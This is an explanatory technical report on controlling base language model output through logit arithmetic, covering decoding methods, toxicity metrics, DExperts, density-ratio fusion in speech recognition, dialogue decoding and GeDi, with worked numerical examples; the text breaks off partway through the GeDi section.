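# Combining language model logits to control text generation before instruction tuning: GeDi, DExperts and contrastive decoding

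## Base models, logits and the arithmetic of combining them

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. A program generates text by picking a piece, appending it and running the model again. Between 2019 and 2022, most researchers who wanted to control the generated text worked with base models, which are trained only to predict text and not tuned afterwards to follow instructions or suit people's preferences. Some retrained the model for each purpose. Others left its weights (the numbers that training sets) unchanged and used the scores of other models to correct its scores for the next piece at each step. These raw scores are called logits, and adding, subtracting or scaling the logits of several models is called logit arithmetic. GeDi, FUDGE, DExperts and contrastive decoding are the best-known methods of this kind. Researchers used them mainly to keep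 a model from producing abusive text, to make its tone positive or negative, to keep it on a topic, or to improve its prose.

### From scores to text

GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, was the base model in most of these experiments. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes four sizes, from 117 million to 1,542 million parameters. OpenAI trained the models only to predict the next word from the words before it. The training text was about 8 million documents (40 gigabytes) from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted.

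Strictly, the model predicts tokens. A token is a common word, a fragment of a rarer word or a single byte, and GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. Given the text so far, the network computes a list z of 50,257 logits, one for each token. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the list into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

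P(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities, because adding 10 to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same factor. The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between logits, and all the later arithmetic relies on this. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the text before it.

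The next step is to choose a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, and beam search refines this by keeping several candidate continuations and looking for the one with the highest total probability. Both work badly for open-ended writing. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2 Large the opening of a story about unicorns in the Andes. Beam search repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over, while drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities made the story drift into nonsense about "Bolivian Cavalleros".

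They blamed the drift on the tail of the distribution, the tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together hold a good deal of probability. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) points out that the softmax makes this tail unavoidable, because an exponential is never zero and so even absurd tokens get some probability. If the bad tokens hold 2% of the probability at each step, a passage of 100 tokens has only about a 13% chance of avoiding them all, and each bad token becomes part of the context for everything after it.

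Truncation discards unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen p. Suppose four tokens have probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. Top-k with k = 2 keeps the first two and rescales them to 0.625 and 0.375. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 keeps three, because the first two add up to only 0.80, and rescales them to about 0.53, 0.32 and 0.16. Nucleus sampling keeps more tokens when many continuations are reasonable and fewer when only one or two are, whereas top-k with a fixed k always keeps the same number. A third setting, temperature, is a constant that divides all the logits before the softmax. Values below 1 sharpen the distribution and values above 1 flatten it.

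Truncation was used for some years without much theory to explain why it worked. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson et al., 2023) later proved that discarding every token below a probability threshold can guarantee that each surviving token has a nonzero probability in the true distribution of language. The paper also drew on a known source of error called the softmax bottleneck. A model computes its tens of thousands of logits from a much shorter list of numbers (1,600 in the largest GPT-2), so it cannot represent every distribution it might need.

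### Steering a model that takes no instructions

Base models did not respond well to the direct requests that people now give chatbots. Fortune (2022) gave the example of asking GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2, to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. The model might well respond with more phrases of the same sort. This is a reasonable prediction, since a request on a web page may well appear in a list of similar requests. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes GPT-3 as trained to predict the next word on internet text "rather than to safely perform the language task that the user wants".

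Users could write an opening whose natural continuation was the text they wanted. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) called GPT-2 "chameleon-like" because its output took on the style and content of the prompt. This gives users real but loose control, and it fails when the prompt itself makes unwanted text likely. *DEXPERTS* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) uses the opening "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". The most likely next words lead towards violence against her, and a writing tool has to continue the sentence the user typed.

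The task is to generate a continuation that follows naturally from a prompt and has a wanted attribute, such as a positive tone, or lacks an unwanted one, such as toxicity. The system receives the attribute as a labelled collection of texts, a classifier or a list of words, rather than as an instruction in the prompt.

Instruction tuning removed much of the need for combining logits to control text. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) further trained a 137-billion-parameter base model on more than 60 datasets rewritten as plain-language instructions. The tuned model did far better than the untuned one on kinds of task that were not in that training, and they noted that the untuned model was not suitable for natural instructions. OpenAI had added an early instruction-following version of GPT-3 to its commercial service in January 2021, and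 it made such models the default a year later.

"Before instruction tuning" describes the models and only loosely the period. Li, Holtzman and colleagues published *Contrastive Decoding* in October 2022, after instruction tuning had been introduced, but they ran their experiments on GPT-2 and OPT, a family of openly released models, in versions without instruction tuning.

### How researchers scored the results

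Most of the detoxification experiments use two measures from *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020). The team split 100,000 sentences of web text in half and used the first halves as prompts. They generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt and scored each one from 0 to 1 with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity detector.

Average maximum toxicity takes the worst of the 25 scores for each prompt and averages these worst scores over all prompts:

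average maximum toxicity = (1/N) Σₚ max(s₁, …, s₂₅)

where N is the number of prompts and s₁ to s₂₅ are the scores for prompt p. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more. The smallest GPT-2, given prompts that were not themselves toxic, had an average maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48.

Both numbers depend on the worst of several continuations, so both rise with the number of continuations. If every continuation had the same independent 2.6% chance of being toxic, the toxicity probability would be 0.48 with 25 continuations but only 0.23 with 10. The gap is smaller in practice because real prompts vary, but a method always looks better when scored on 10 continuations than on 25. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a multilingual successor, still uses both measures, with 10 continuations per prompt.

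A model could avoid toxicity by writing gibberish, so researchers also measured fluency, usually as output perplexity. This is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token that a separate, usually larger, language model assigns to the generated text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) )

where T is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 25 means that the scoring model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 25 equally likely tokens. Papers report lower as better, which is true only up to a point. Holtzman and colleagues found that text stuck in a loop has very low perplexity, and they argued that the right target is the perplexity of human writing. The scoring model also has habits of its own. When GPT-2 XL grades the output of GPT-2 Large, as it did for Liu and colleagues, text that merely resembles GPT-2's usual output has an advantage.

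Counting distinct n-grams shows how repetitive a text is. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) counted the different single words and the different pairs of adjacent words in a system's output and divided each count by the total number of words. "The cat and the dog" has four different words out of five, so its distinct-1 is 0.8. Later papers add distinct-3, for runs of three words, and compute the ratios over the 25 continuations of a prompt. Random words would score very well, so the measure means little unless perplexity is reported with it.

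### Retraining, control codes and altered activations

Logit arithmetic had three main alternatives. The simplest was to train the model further on the kind of text wanted. Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) named this domain-adaptive pretraining, or DAPT, in *Don't Stop Pretraining*. They continued the original training of RoBERTa, a model for analysing text, on millions of unlabelled documents from one field and then tested it on classification. The gains could be large when the field was very different from the original training data. For example, the score for sorting citations in computational linguistics papers by purpose rose from 63.0 to 75.4.

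Gehman and colleagues applied the method to generation by training GPT-2 further on about 150,000 non-toxic web documents. Average maximum toxicity on non-toxic prompts fell from 0.51 to 0.37. The same procedure with toxic documents raised it to 0.69, so the effect depended on the choice of text. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) still discusses the method as a current way to adapt large language models to a technical field. Its drawback for steering is that every attribute needs its own retrained copy of the model, and by 2021 the largest models were too big for most researchers to retrain even once.

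Control can also be built in during pretraining. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) trained a model of 1.63 billion parameters from scratch on 140 gigabytes of text, with a control code in front of every training sequence to mark its source, such as Wikipedia, Amazon reviews or a particular Reddit forum. The model therefore learns the probability of each token given both the preceding text and the code. From the prompt "A knife", it generated a passage about a blade coming through a hole and a scream when given the code for horror stories, and a review saying the knife "does the job well", with a rating of 4.0, when given the code for reviews. A model like this, which generates text given a label, is called a class-conditional language model.

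The codes have to exist before training begins, and training took about two weeks on 256 processor cores. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) added that such codes are little help in specifying what a model should avoid, and that samples generated under one code tend to resemble the training text from that code's source, whatever the prompt. Gehman and colleagues tried a version that needed less compute, training GPT-2 further with a toxic or non-toxic marker in front of each document. Generating with the non-toxic marker lowered average maximum toxicity only from 0.51 to 0.49.

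*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduces PPLM, which changes a model's internal activations without changing its weights. PPLM attaches a small attribute model to GPT-2. The attribute model can be a list of topic words or a single-layer classifier with roughly a thousand parameters per attribute. GPT-2 is a transformer, so it stores numbers called keys and values for each earlier token, and its predictions depend on earlier tokens only through these keys and values. For each new token, PPLM runs the model forward and estimates how probable the wanted attribute is. It then computes the direction in which a small change to the stored keys and values would raise that probability, shifts them that way, and repeats the shift 3 to 10 times. The model then uses the shifted keys and values to produce the distribution for the next token.

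Without constraints, this process soon produces nonsense that satisfies the classifier. PPLM therefore penalises departures from the original model's predictions. Before sampling, it also multiplies the altered and original distributions together, each raised to a power, which is equivalent to taking a weighted sum of their logits.

Krause and colleagues timed PPLM on GPT-2 XL at 3.116 seconds per token, about 52 times as long as the 0.060 seconds the model took alone.

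Gehman and colleagues tested all these approaches on the smallest GPT-2. They also tested two cruder ones: a filter that blocks a list of swear words, and "vocabulary shifting", which adds a fixed bonus to the logits of tokens associated with non-toxic text. Their results for non-toxic prompts were as follows.

| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unsteered | 0.51 | 0.48 |
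| DAPT on non-toxic text | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Non-toxic marker before the text | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Word filter | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Vocabulary shifting | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| PPLM (10 continuations per prompt) | 0.32 | 0.17 |

PPLM looks best in this comparison, but it was so slow that the team sampled 10 continuations per prompt for it and 25 for every other method. Taking fewer samples would by itself lower both of PPLM's toxicity scores. Liu and colleagues later retrained its classifier for GPT-2 Large and found that PPLM barely reduced average maximum toxicity, from 0.527 without steering to 0.520. DAPT is therefore a safer pick as the best method.

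Vocabulary shifting is the simplest form of logit arithmetic, and its results are weak, probably because it gives a token the same bonus in every sentence. For example, "her" is harmless in almost every context but a bad continuation of "he grabbed". Handling both cases requires a correction that depends on the context, which a second language model can provide.

### Adding one model and subtracting another

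Let z be the logits of the base model at some step. Let z⁺ be the logits of an expert, a model whose preferences are to be added, and z⁻ those of an anti-expert, a model of unwanted text. All three models read the same text so far. In the form that Liu and colleagues gave it, the combined distribution is

P̃ = softmax( z + α(z⁺ − z⁻) )

where α is the control strength. At α = 0 the base model is unchanged, and a negative α steers the opposite way. In DExperts the expert and the anti-expert are small models tuned on wanted and unwanted text; other methods fill the two places differently.

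The formula is easier to interpret in terms of probabilities. Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives log P(i) = zᵢ − c, where c is the logarithm of the sum in the denominator and is the same for every token. The expert and the anti-expert have constants of their own, c⁺ and c⁻. Substituting,

zᵢ + α(zᵢ⁺ − zᵢ⁻) = log P(i) + α[log P⁺(i) − log P⁻(i)] + c + α(c⁺ − c⁻)

The last two terms do not depend on i. They add the same amount to every token's score, and the softmax ignores such additions. Exponentiating what is left gives

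P̃(i) ∝ P(i) · ( P⁺(i) / P⁻(i) )^α

where the sign ∝ means "after rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one". The base model's probability for each token is multiplied by a factor that compares the expert with the anti-expert. The logarithm of P⁺/P⁻ is the log-ratio, and a distribution built this way, by multiplying several models' probabilities each raised to a power, is a product of experts. The anti-expert simply has a negative power. It also follows that log-probabilities can stand in for logits throughout.

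With a vocabulary of four tokens the calculation fits in a table.

| Token | Base P | Expert P⁺ | Anti-expert P⁻ | P⁺/P⁻ | Result, α = 1 | Result, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

For α = 1, multiplying each base probability by its ratio gives 0.25, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.05. Dividing these by their sum, 1.20, gives the column in the table. For α = 2, squaring the ratios before multiplying gives 0.125, 1.20, 0.60 and 0.05, which add up to 1.975.

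Token A starts as the most likely token but has almost no probability left at α = 2, although the expert alone still gives it 0.30. Token B ends at 0.61, higher than in any of the three models, because the combination extrapolates along the difference between expert and anti-expert instead of averaging the models. A larger α extrapolates further. Tokens B and C have the same ratio of expert to anti-expert probability, so B stays twice as likely as C, as in the base model. The expert and anti-expert agree on D, so the formula leaves its score unchanged, and its probability falls slightly only because B and C gain. The reason for subtracting a model is that agreement cancels in this way whatever its cause. If the expert and anti-expert both learned from internet comments, for example, the influence of that shared style largely cancels, leaving the differences between the two models.

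However, the ratio can make a very unlikely token probable. If a fifth token has a probability of 0.0001 under the base model, 0.001 under the expert and 0.000001 under the anti-expert, its expert-to-anti-expert ratio is 1,000. Although all three models give it a low probability, it takes about 8% of the combined probability at α = 1 and about 98% at α = 2. Models are also least reliable at small probabilities, so a ratio like this may well be noise.

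Liu and colleagues dealt with the problem by applying top-k or nucleus truncation to the base model alone, setting the logits of all discarded tokens to minus infinity, and only then adding the correction. With p = 0.9 in the example, truncation keeps A, B and C and removes D and the fifth token, and α = 2 gives the remaining tokens probabilities of about 0.06, 0.62 and 0.31. No correction, however strong, can bring back a token that was removed because the base model ranked it too low.

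The models must divide text into the same tokens so that their logits have matching entries to add or subtract. Each added model must also run once for every token generated. This takes little computation when the added model is much smaller than the base model, and it avoids PPLM's repeated backward passes through the network.

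## Earlier uses of the same arithmetic in speech recognition and dialogue

Multiplying and dividing the probabilities of several models was already familiar when researchers applied it to GPT-2. Speech researchers used it to fit a recogniser to a new kind of speech, and dialogue researchers used it to stop chatbots from giving the same dull answer to everything. The speech experiments are especially informative because a transcript is either right or wrong, so they show fairly precisely how much it helps to multiply by one model's probabilities and how much it helps to divide by another's.

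### Products of experts

Liu and colleagues credit the product of experts to Geoffrey Hinton, whose 2002 paper *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* was about training such a combination as a single model. The methods in this report train each model separately and multiply their probabilities only when generating text, but multiplying has the same effect.

Suppose one model gives three words probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and another gives them 0.01, 0.39 and 0.60. Averaging the two models gives 0.305, 0.39 and 0.305, so all three words remain likely. Multiplying and rescaling gives about 0.04, 0.93 and 0.04. The first and third words nearly disappear because each has a very low probability in one of the models. A probability of exactly zero in any model would remove a word completely, however high its probability in the others. Softmax probabilities are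 never zero, so a single model can make a word very unlikely but cannot rule it out.

A negative exponent reverses the veto, so a low probability from that model raises a word's score. Dividing the first model's probabilities by the second's gives the first word about 98% of the total because the second model gave it only 0.01. When all the exponents are positive, a word that every model rates as more probable than another is also more probable in the product. An anti-expert removes this guarantee, which is why the fifth token in the earlier example could dominate the result although all three models ranked it last.

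### Adding a language model to a speech recogniser

An end-to-end speech recogniser is a single neural network trained on recordings paired with transcripts. Given audio X, it assigns a probability P(W|X) to each possible word sequence W. Plain text is usually far more plentiful than transcribed audio, so researchers wanted to bring in a language model trained on text alone. The standard way to do this is shallow fusion, which adds the language model's weighted score to the recogniser's:

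score(W) = log P(W|X) + λ log P(W) + β|W|

Here λ is the weight of the language model, |W| is the length of the sequence and β is a reward for each token. Log-probabilities are negative, so every extra word lowers the language model's score, and without the reward this would favour transcripts that are too short. A beam search then looks for the transcript with the highest combined score.

Shallow fusion is a product of two experts, with exponents 1 and λ and no subtraction. McDermott, Sak and Variani (2020), in *A Density Ratio Approach to Language Model Fusion*, described it as the most popular method of its kind. Methods that trained the recogniser and the language model to work together had not replaced it, partly because shallow fusion needs no retraining.

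### Subtracting the language of the training data

A speech recogniser trained on YouTube videos also learns which words tend to follow which in those videos. Shallow fusion adds the word predictions of a separate language model without removing those the recogniser learned in training. McDermott, Sak and Variani used Bayes' rule to work out what to remove.

Let the subscript s mark the source domain, where the recogniser was trained, and t the target domain, where it will be used. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the sound given the words in each domain:

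pₛ(X|W) = pₛ(X) · Pₛ(W|X) / Pₛ(W)

pₜ(X|W) = pₜ(X) · Pₜ(W|X) / Pₜ(W)

Now assume that the same words sound roughly the same in both domains, so that the two left-hand sides are equal. Solving for the recogniser one would like to have gives

Pₜ(W|X) = Pₛ(W|X) · [Pₜ(W) / Pₛ(W)] · [pₛ(X) / pₜ(X)]

The last bracket depends only on the audio. It is the same for every candidate transcript and cannot change their order, so it drops out. Taking logarithms, and adding weights and a length reward as in shallow fusion, gives the density ratio score:

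score(W) = log Pₛ(W|X) + λₜ log Pₜ(W) − λₛ log Pₛ(W) + β|W|

Pₛ(W) is computed by a language model trained on the transcripts in the recogniser's training data. Each term except the length reward has a counterpart in DExperts.

| Part of the formula | Density ratio | DExperts |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Recogniser, log Pₛ(W\|X) | Base model, log P |
| Added | Target-domain language model, log Pₜ(W) | Expert, log P⁺ |
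| Subtracted | Source-domain language model, log Pₛ(W) | Anti-expert, log P⁻ |
| Weights | λₜ and λₛ | α for both |
| Length reward | β for each token | None |

Setting both weights to α and β to zero gives the general formula, log P + α(log P⁺ − log P⁻). In speech recognition, however, only the main model receives the audio, while all three models in DExperts read the same text. The recogniser also searches for the single best transcript, whereas DExperts samples tokens.

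Speech recognition systems had long divided by a prior. In the "hybrid" systems that Hervé Bourlard and Nelson Morgan described in 1994, a neural network estimated the probability of each speech sound at each moment, and the system divided that probability by how common the sound was overall. McDermott and colleagues presented their method as the same step applied to whole word sequences.

### What the subtraction added

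They trained a recogniser on about 190,000 hours of YouTube audio and tested it on recordings from a Voice Search service, where people speak short queries. The two language models had about 30 million parameters each, compared with the recogniser's 340 million. They trained one on the YouTube transcripts and the other on 21 million Voice Search transcripts. They measured word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken.

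The recogniser alone had an error rate of 11.3% on YouTube and 17.5% on Voice Search. Shallow fusion, which adds the target model, lowered the Voice Search rate to 14.5%. The density ratio lowered it to 13.0% with equal weights and 12.5% with separately tuned weights.

The density ratio's extra gain over shallow fusion appears to have come mainly from fewer missing and extra words. Shallow fusion had already cut wrong words from 9.6% to 5.8%, and the density ratio improved this only to 5.7%. But shallow fusion had raised missing words from 3.9% to 4.6% and left extra words at 4.1%, and the density ratio reduced these to 3.9% and 2.9%. A likely reason is that the added model penalises every word, while the subtracted model cancels most of that penalty and leaves the difference between the domains. The tuned length rewards fit this explanation, since shallow fusion needed a reward of 0.6 per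 token and the density ratio worked best with a value slightly below zero.

McDermott and colleagues also trained the recogniser further on different amounts of Voice Search audio and applied both methods again. The table gives word error rates in per cent. The density ratio uses separately tuned weights in the first two rows and equal weights in the others.

| Voice Search audio used in training | Recogniser alone | Shallow fusion | Density ratio |
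|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5 | 14.5 | 12.5 |
| 10 hours | 12.5 | 11.0 | 10.1 |
| 100 hours | 10.6 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| 1,000 hours | 9.5 | 8.8 | 8.5 |
| 21,000 hours | 7.8 | 7.7 | 7.4 |

Training the recogniser on ten hours of transcribed audio improved it as much as using the density ratio without any transcribed audio. The arithmetic is therefore most useful when suitable training data is missing. It never came close to matching the result of training on all 21,000 hours, though it still helped a little after that training.

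The derivation implies that both weights should be 1, but on the tuning data the error rate was about 16.3% with both weights at 1 and about 13.1% with both at 0.5. McDermott and colleagues called the need for such weights a clear weakness. They suggested that the recogniser's internal model of wording might be cruder than a separate language model, in which case subtracting the separate model in full removes too much. Liu and colleagues later used a weight above 1, α = 2, for detoxification. They had no correct transcript to overshoot, and they wanted text that was further from toxic comments than ordinary writing is.

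Meng, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2020) addressed the same mismatch in *Internal Language Model Estimation for Domain-Adaptive End-to-End Speech Recognition*. They removed the recogniser's acoustic input to estimate how it scored each word from the preceding words alone, then subtracted those scores. Their method consistently outperformed the density ratio and did not need the source-domain model.

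Other tests have been less favourable to subtraction. *Residual Language Model for End-to-end Speech Recognition* (Tsunoo, Kashiwagi and colleagues, 2022) reports that a recogniser trained on English audiobooks and tested on TED talks had a word error rate of 12.6% with shallow fusion and 12.7% with the density ratio. For a Japanese recogniser trained on lectures and tested on television programmes, however, the density ratio cut the character error rate from 24.6% to 21.9%, compared with 23.7% for the method of Meng and colleagues.

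Speech researchers still use both methods, now with recognisers built on large language models. Futami and Kawahara (2026), in *Merging the Knowledge of LLMs for Automatic Speech Recognition*, adapted one such system, based on a Llama model of about a billion parameters, from audiobooks to company earnings calls. The word error rate fell from 11.2% to 9.1% with shallow fusion and 9.0% with the density ratio, so subtraction helped very little. The two extra language models, each about as large as the one inside the recogniser, raised the total from 1.4 to 3.4 billion parameters and the computing time by 40%. Futami and Kawahara therefore tried adding and subtracting the models' weight changes instead of their scores. This added no parameters or computing time when the system ran, but it lowered the error rate only to 10.6%.

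### Avoiding bland replies

In dialogue, the subtracted model served a different purpose, which was to discourage stock replies. Li and colleagues, whose 2015 paper introduced the distinct-n measures, trained networks on film subtitles and Twitter conversations to reply to messages. In response to "How old are you?", the subtitle model ranked "I don't know" far above any actual age. Four stock phrases like this made up 32% of its replies.

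Such a reply is likely after almost any message. They therefore divided each reply's probability given the message by its probability without one, and chose the reply T to a message S that maximised

log P(T|S) − λ log P(T)

At λ = 1 this is the pointwise mutual information between message and reply, which measures how much more likely the message makes the reply. Suppose "I don't know" has a probability of 0.02 after the question about age and 0.01 in general, while the probabilities for "Twenty-five" are 0.002 and 0.0001. The question makes the first reply twice as likely and the second 20 times as likely. Ordinary decoding picks "I don't know", but decoding with any λ above 0.5 picks "Twenty-five".

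The objective above also fits the general formula, with the reply model as both base model and expert and the unconditional model as anti-expert. The score is then (1 + α) log P(T|S) − α log P(T), which ranks replies in the same order as that objective when λ = α/(1 + α).

The drawback was bad grammar. The unconditional model gives high probability to fluent sentences as well as bland ones, so subtracting its score penalises both. In theory a λ below 1 should have prevented this, but the system still picked ungrammatical replies. Li and colleagues observed that the errors tended to come late in a sentence, whereas the first few words largely determined its content. They therefore applied the subtraction only to the first few words and used the reply model alone for the rest.

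They also found a version without subtraction. By Bayes' rule, log P(T) equals log P(T|S) + log P(S) − log P(S|T). Substituting this, and dropping log P(S) because it is the same for every reply, gives

(1 − λ) log P(T|S) + λ log P(S|T)

For λ between 0 and 1 both weights are positive, so this is an ordinary product of experts in which the reply model can still rule out ungrammatical replies. The new term measures how well the message could be guessed from the reply. Computing it requires a complete reply, so the system first had to generate a long list of candidates with a beam of 200 and then reorder them. *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?* (2018) describes the practical drawbacks: the need to train a second, reversed model, and the dependence of both versions on candidate lists from beam search.

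On film dialogue, the subtractive version raised distinct-2 from 0.014 to 0.066 and BLEU, which measures overlap with the replies people gave, from 1.28 to 1.74. The reordering version reached only 0.030 and 1.44, because most of the candidates it reordered were dull. On Twitter it did better than subtraction, with a BLEU of 5.22 against 4.86, and human judges preferred it to the ordinary model by a small margin. However, the judges had been told to favour specific replies over generic ones, so their preference is weak evidence of overall quality.

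### Hand-made features and trained discriminators

Another approach, often called weighted decoding, added scores that did not come from language models. Ghazvininejad, Shi and colleagues (2017), in *Hafez*, built a poetry generator with sliders for style. For each possible next word w, it computed

score(w) = log P(w) + Σᵢ wᵢ fᵢ(w)

where each fᵢ is a simple feature and wᵢ is its weight. The eight features included swearing, alliteration, word length, repetition and a word's sentiment according to a fixed list. A word that the user asked for received a bonus of 5, which multiplies its odds by about 148.

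The original poetry system took 20 seconds to write four lines. Moving the work to a graphics processor and shrinking the vocabulary cut this to 2 seconds. In 71% of trials, users rated at least one adjusted poem above the default, but they had to make at least five, which gave them several chances to find a better one. Like vocabulary shifting, the sentiment feature ignored context.

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Write with Cooperative Discriminators*, replaced such lists with four trained networks that scored a passage for repetition, contradiction, relevance and word choice. The system learned how much weight to give each score. At every step it extended each of 10 partial texts with its 10 most likely next words, then ran the discriminators on the resulting 100 candidates. It could postpone only the contradiction score until the end of a sentence. A language model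 scores its whole vocabulary in one pass, which is a large part of why it was practical for later methods to use one as the guide.

In comparisons of hotel reviews, judges preferred the full system 47% of the time and the plain language model 34% of the time. When Holtzman and colleagues tested the discriminators one at a time, each improved the quality it was designed for, but only the repetition discriminator improved the text overall.

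### Which of these works the later papers cite

Reference lists give some evidence that one group borrowed from another, which similar formulas alone do not. Holtzman and colleagues cited the dialogue work and Hinton, and noted that their objective is a product of experts whenever the added scores are log-probabilities. *DExperts* cited Hinton, the dialogue work, and Holtzman and colleagues. *Contrastive Decoding*, whose first author is not the Li of the dialogue work, names DExperts as the closest earlier work and treats the dialogue objective as a special case of its own.

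Neither DExperts nor *Contrastive Decoding* cites shallow fusion or the density ratio method, and McDermott and colleagues cited neither Hinton's paper nor the dialogue objective. Speech recognition and text generation seem to have reached the same formula separately. However, the dialogue researchers took the mutual information criterion for their objective from 1980s work on training speech recognisers, and applied it only when choosing replies.

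The connection between Hafez and DExperts is less clear. DExperts does not cite Hafez, but Yejin Choi co-wrote DExperts, the discriminator paper and the 2016 paper behind the Hafez poetry system.

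## Guiding generation with a classifier through Bayes' rule: GeDi and FUDGE

Fixed word bonuses like those in Hafez ignore context, and discriminators that process whole passages are too slow to score every possible next token. GeDi (2020) and FUDGE (2021) both use a classifier to adjust the base model's scores based on the context, without too much computation. They apply Bayes' rule in the same way but estimate one of its terms differently.

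### Bayes' rule for the next token

Let x be the text so far, v a possible next token and a the wanted attribute, for instance a positive tone. There are two ways to write the probability that the next token is v and the text has the attribute:

P(v | x) · P(a | x, v) = P(a | x) · P(v | x, a)

The factor P(a | x) is the same for every v, so it cannot affect the choice between tokens. Dropping it gives

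P(v | x, a) ∝ P(v | x) · P(a | x, v)

The left-hand side is the distribution we want to sample from. The base model supplies the first factor on the right, and a classifier estimates the second, which is the probability that a text beginning with x and then v has the attribute. If one token makes the attribute twice as likely as another token does, its probability relative to that token is twice what it was under the base model.

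The second factor is hard to compute for a whole vocabulary because an ordinary classifier returns only one probability for each text it reads. With GPT-2, the classifier would have to read 50,257 slightly different texts before each token, or about 5 million for a passage of 100 tokens. GeDi obtains all 50,257 probabilities from two runs of a language model. FUDGE keeps an ordinary classifier but applies it only to the 200 tokens that the base model ranks highest.

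### GeDi: one small model under two labels

GeDi, short for "generative discriminator", shares three authors with CTRL and guides generation with the same kind of class-conditional language model. The guide is much smaller than CTRL. It is a 345-million-parameter GPT-2 tuned on labelled text with a control code in front. At each step, GeDi runs the guide twice on the text so far, once with the code for the wanted label and once with the code for the opposite label. Each run gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

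Write P⁺(x, v) for the probability of the whole text, including the candidate token, under the wanted code, and P⁻(x, v) for its probability under the opposite code. If the two labels are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

P(a | x, v) = P⁺(x, v) / [ P⁺(x, v) + P⁻(x, v) ]

For each control code, the program keeps a running product of the token probabilities for the text so far, so adding any candidate token takes one multiplication. The guide is a generative model used here as a classifier, and it scores the entire vocabulary at once.

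In the following example, the guide model was trained on film reviews, and the base model is continuing a story that begins "The old house was". The guide model gives this opening the same probability under both control codes.

| Token | Base P | Guide, positive | Guide, negative | P(positive) | Result | Result, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lovely | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
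| awful | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| empty | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| cinematic | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The "Result" column multiplies the base probability by P(positive) and rescales. The last column squares P(positive) first.

Krause and colleagues found that the plain rule stops working on long texts. Suppose each of the first 100 tokens was 1.1 times as likely under the wanted code as under the opposite one. The whole text is then about 14,000 times as likely under the wanted code, and the formula gives the attribute a probability of 0.9999. A next token that is four times as likely under the opposite code lowers this only to 0.9997. Every candidate token therefore gets nearly the same score, and the guide no longer affects which one is chosen.

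GeDi therefore normalises by length, raising the text's probability under each code to the power α/t before forming the fraction, where t is the number of tokens and α is a learned scale factor. This replaces the accumulated evidence with the average evidence per token. With α = 1, a neutral next token in the same example now gets 0.524, and the token that counts against the attribute gets 0.520.

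These scores are no longer stuck near 1, but they are close together. A second change stretches them apart, by raising the attribute probability to a power ω greater than 1:

P̃(v) ∝ P(v | x) · P(a | x, v)^ω

An exponent of 30 turns the small gap between 0.524 and 0.520 into a penalty of about 18%. Bayes' rule implies ω = 1, so it does not justify the larger exponent. The exponent is a control strength, like α in the general formula.

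GeDi then ranks the candidate tokens by P(a | x, v) and keeps the best ones until their combined share of the reweighted distribution reaches a set minimum. It also keeps any other token whose attribute probability exceeds a threshold, and discards the rest. In the last column of the table, a minimum share of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.7 would leave only "lovely". Unlike top-k and nucleus sampling, this rule can discard a very likely token because it fits the attribute badly. The minimum share prevents the rule from keeping only tokens that the base model would hardly ever produce.

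The remaining change concerns training. A class-conditional model trained only to predict text learns mostly what the two kinds of text have in common, since grammar and subject matter account for most of the prediction. It may therefore be a poor classifier. GeDi's training minimises a mixture of two losses:

L = λ · L_g + (1 − λ) · L_d

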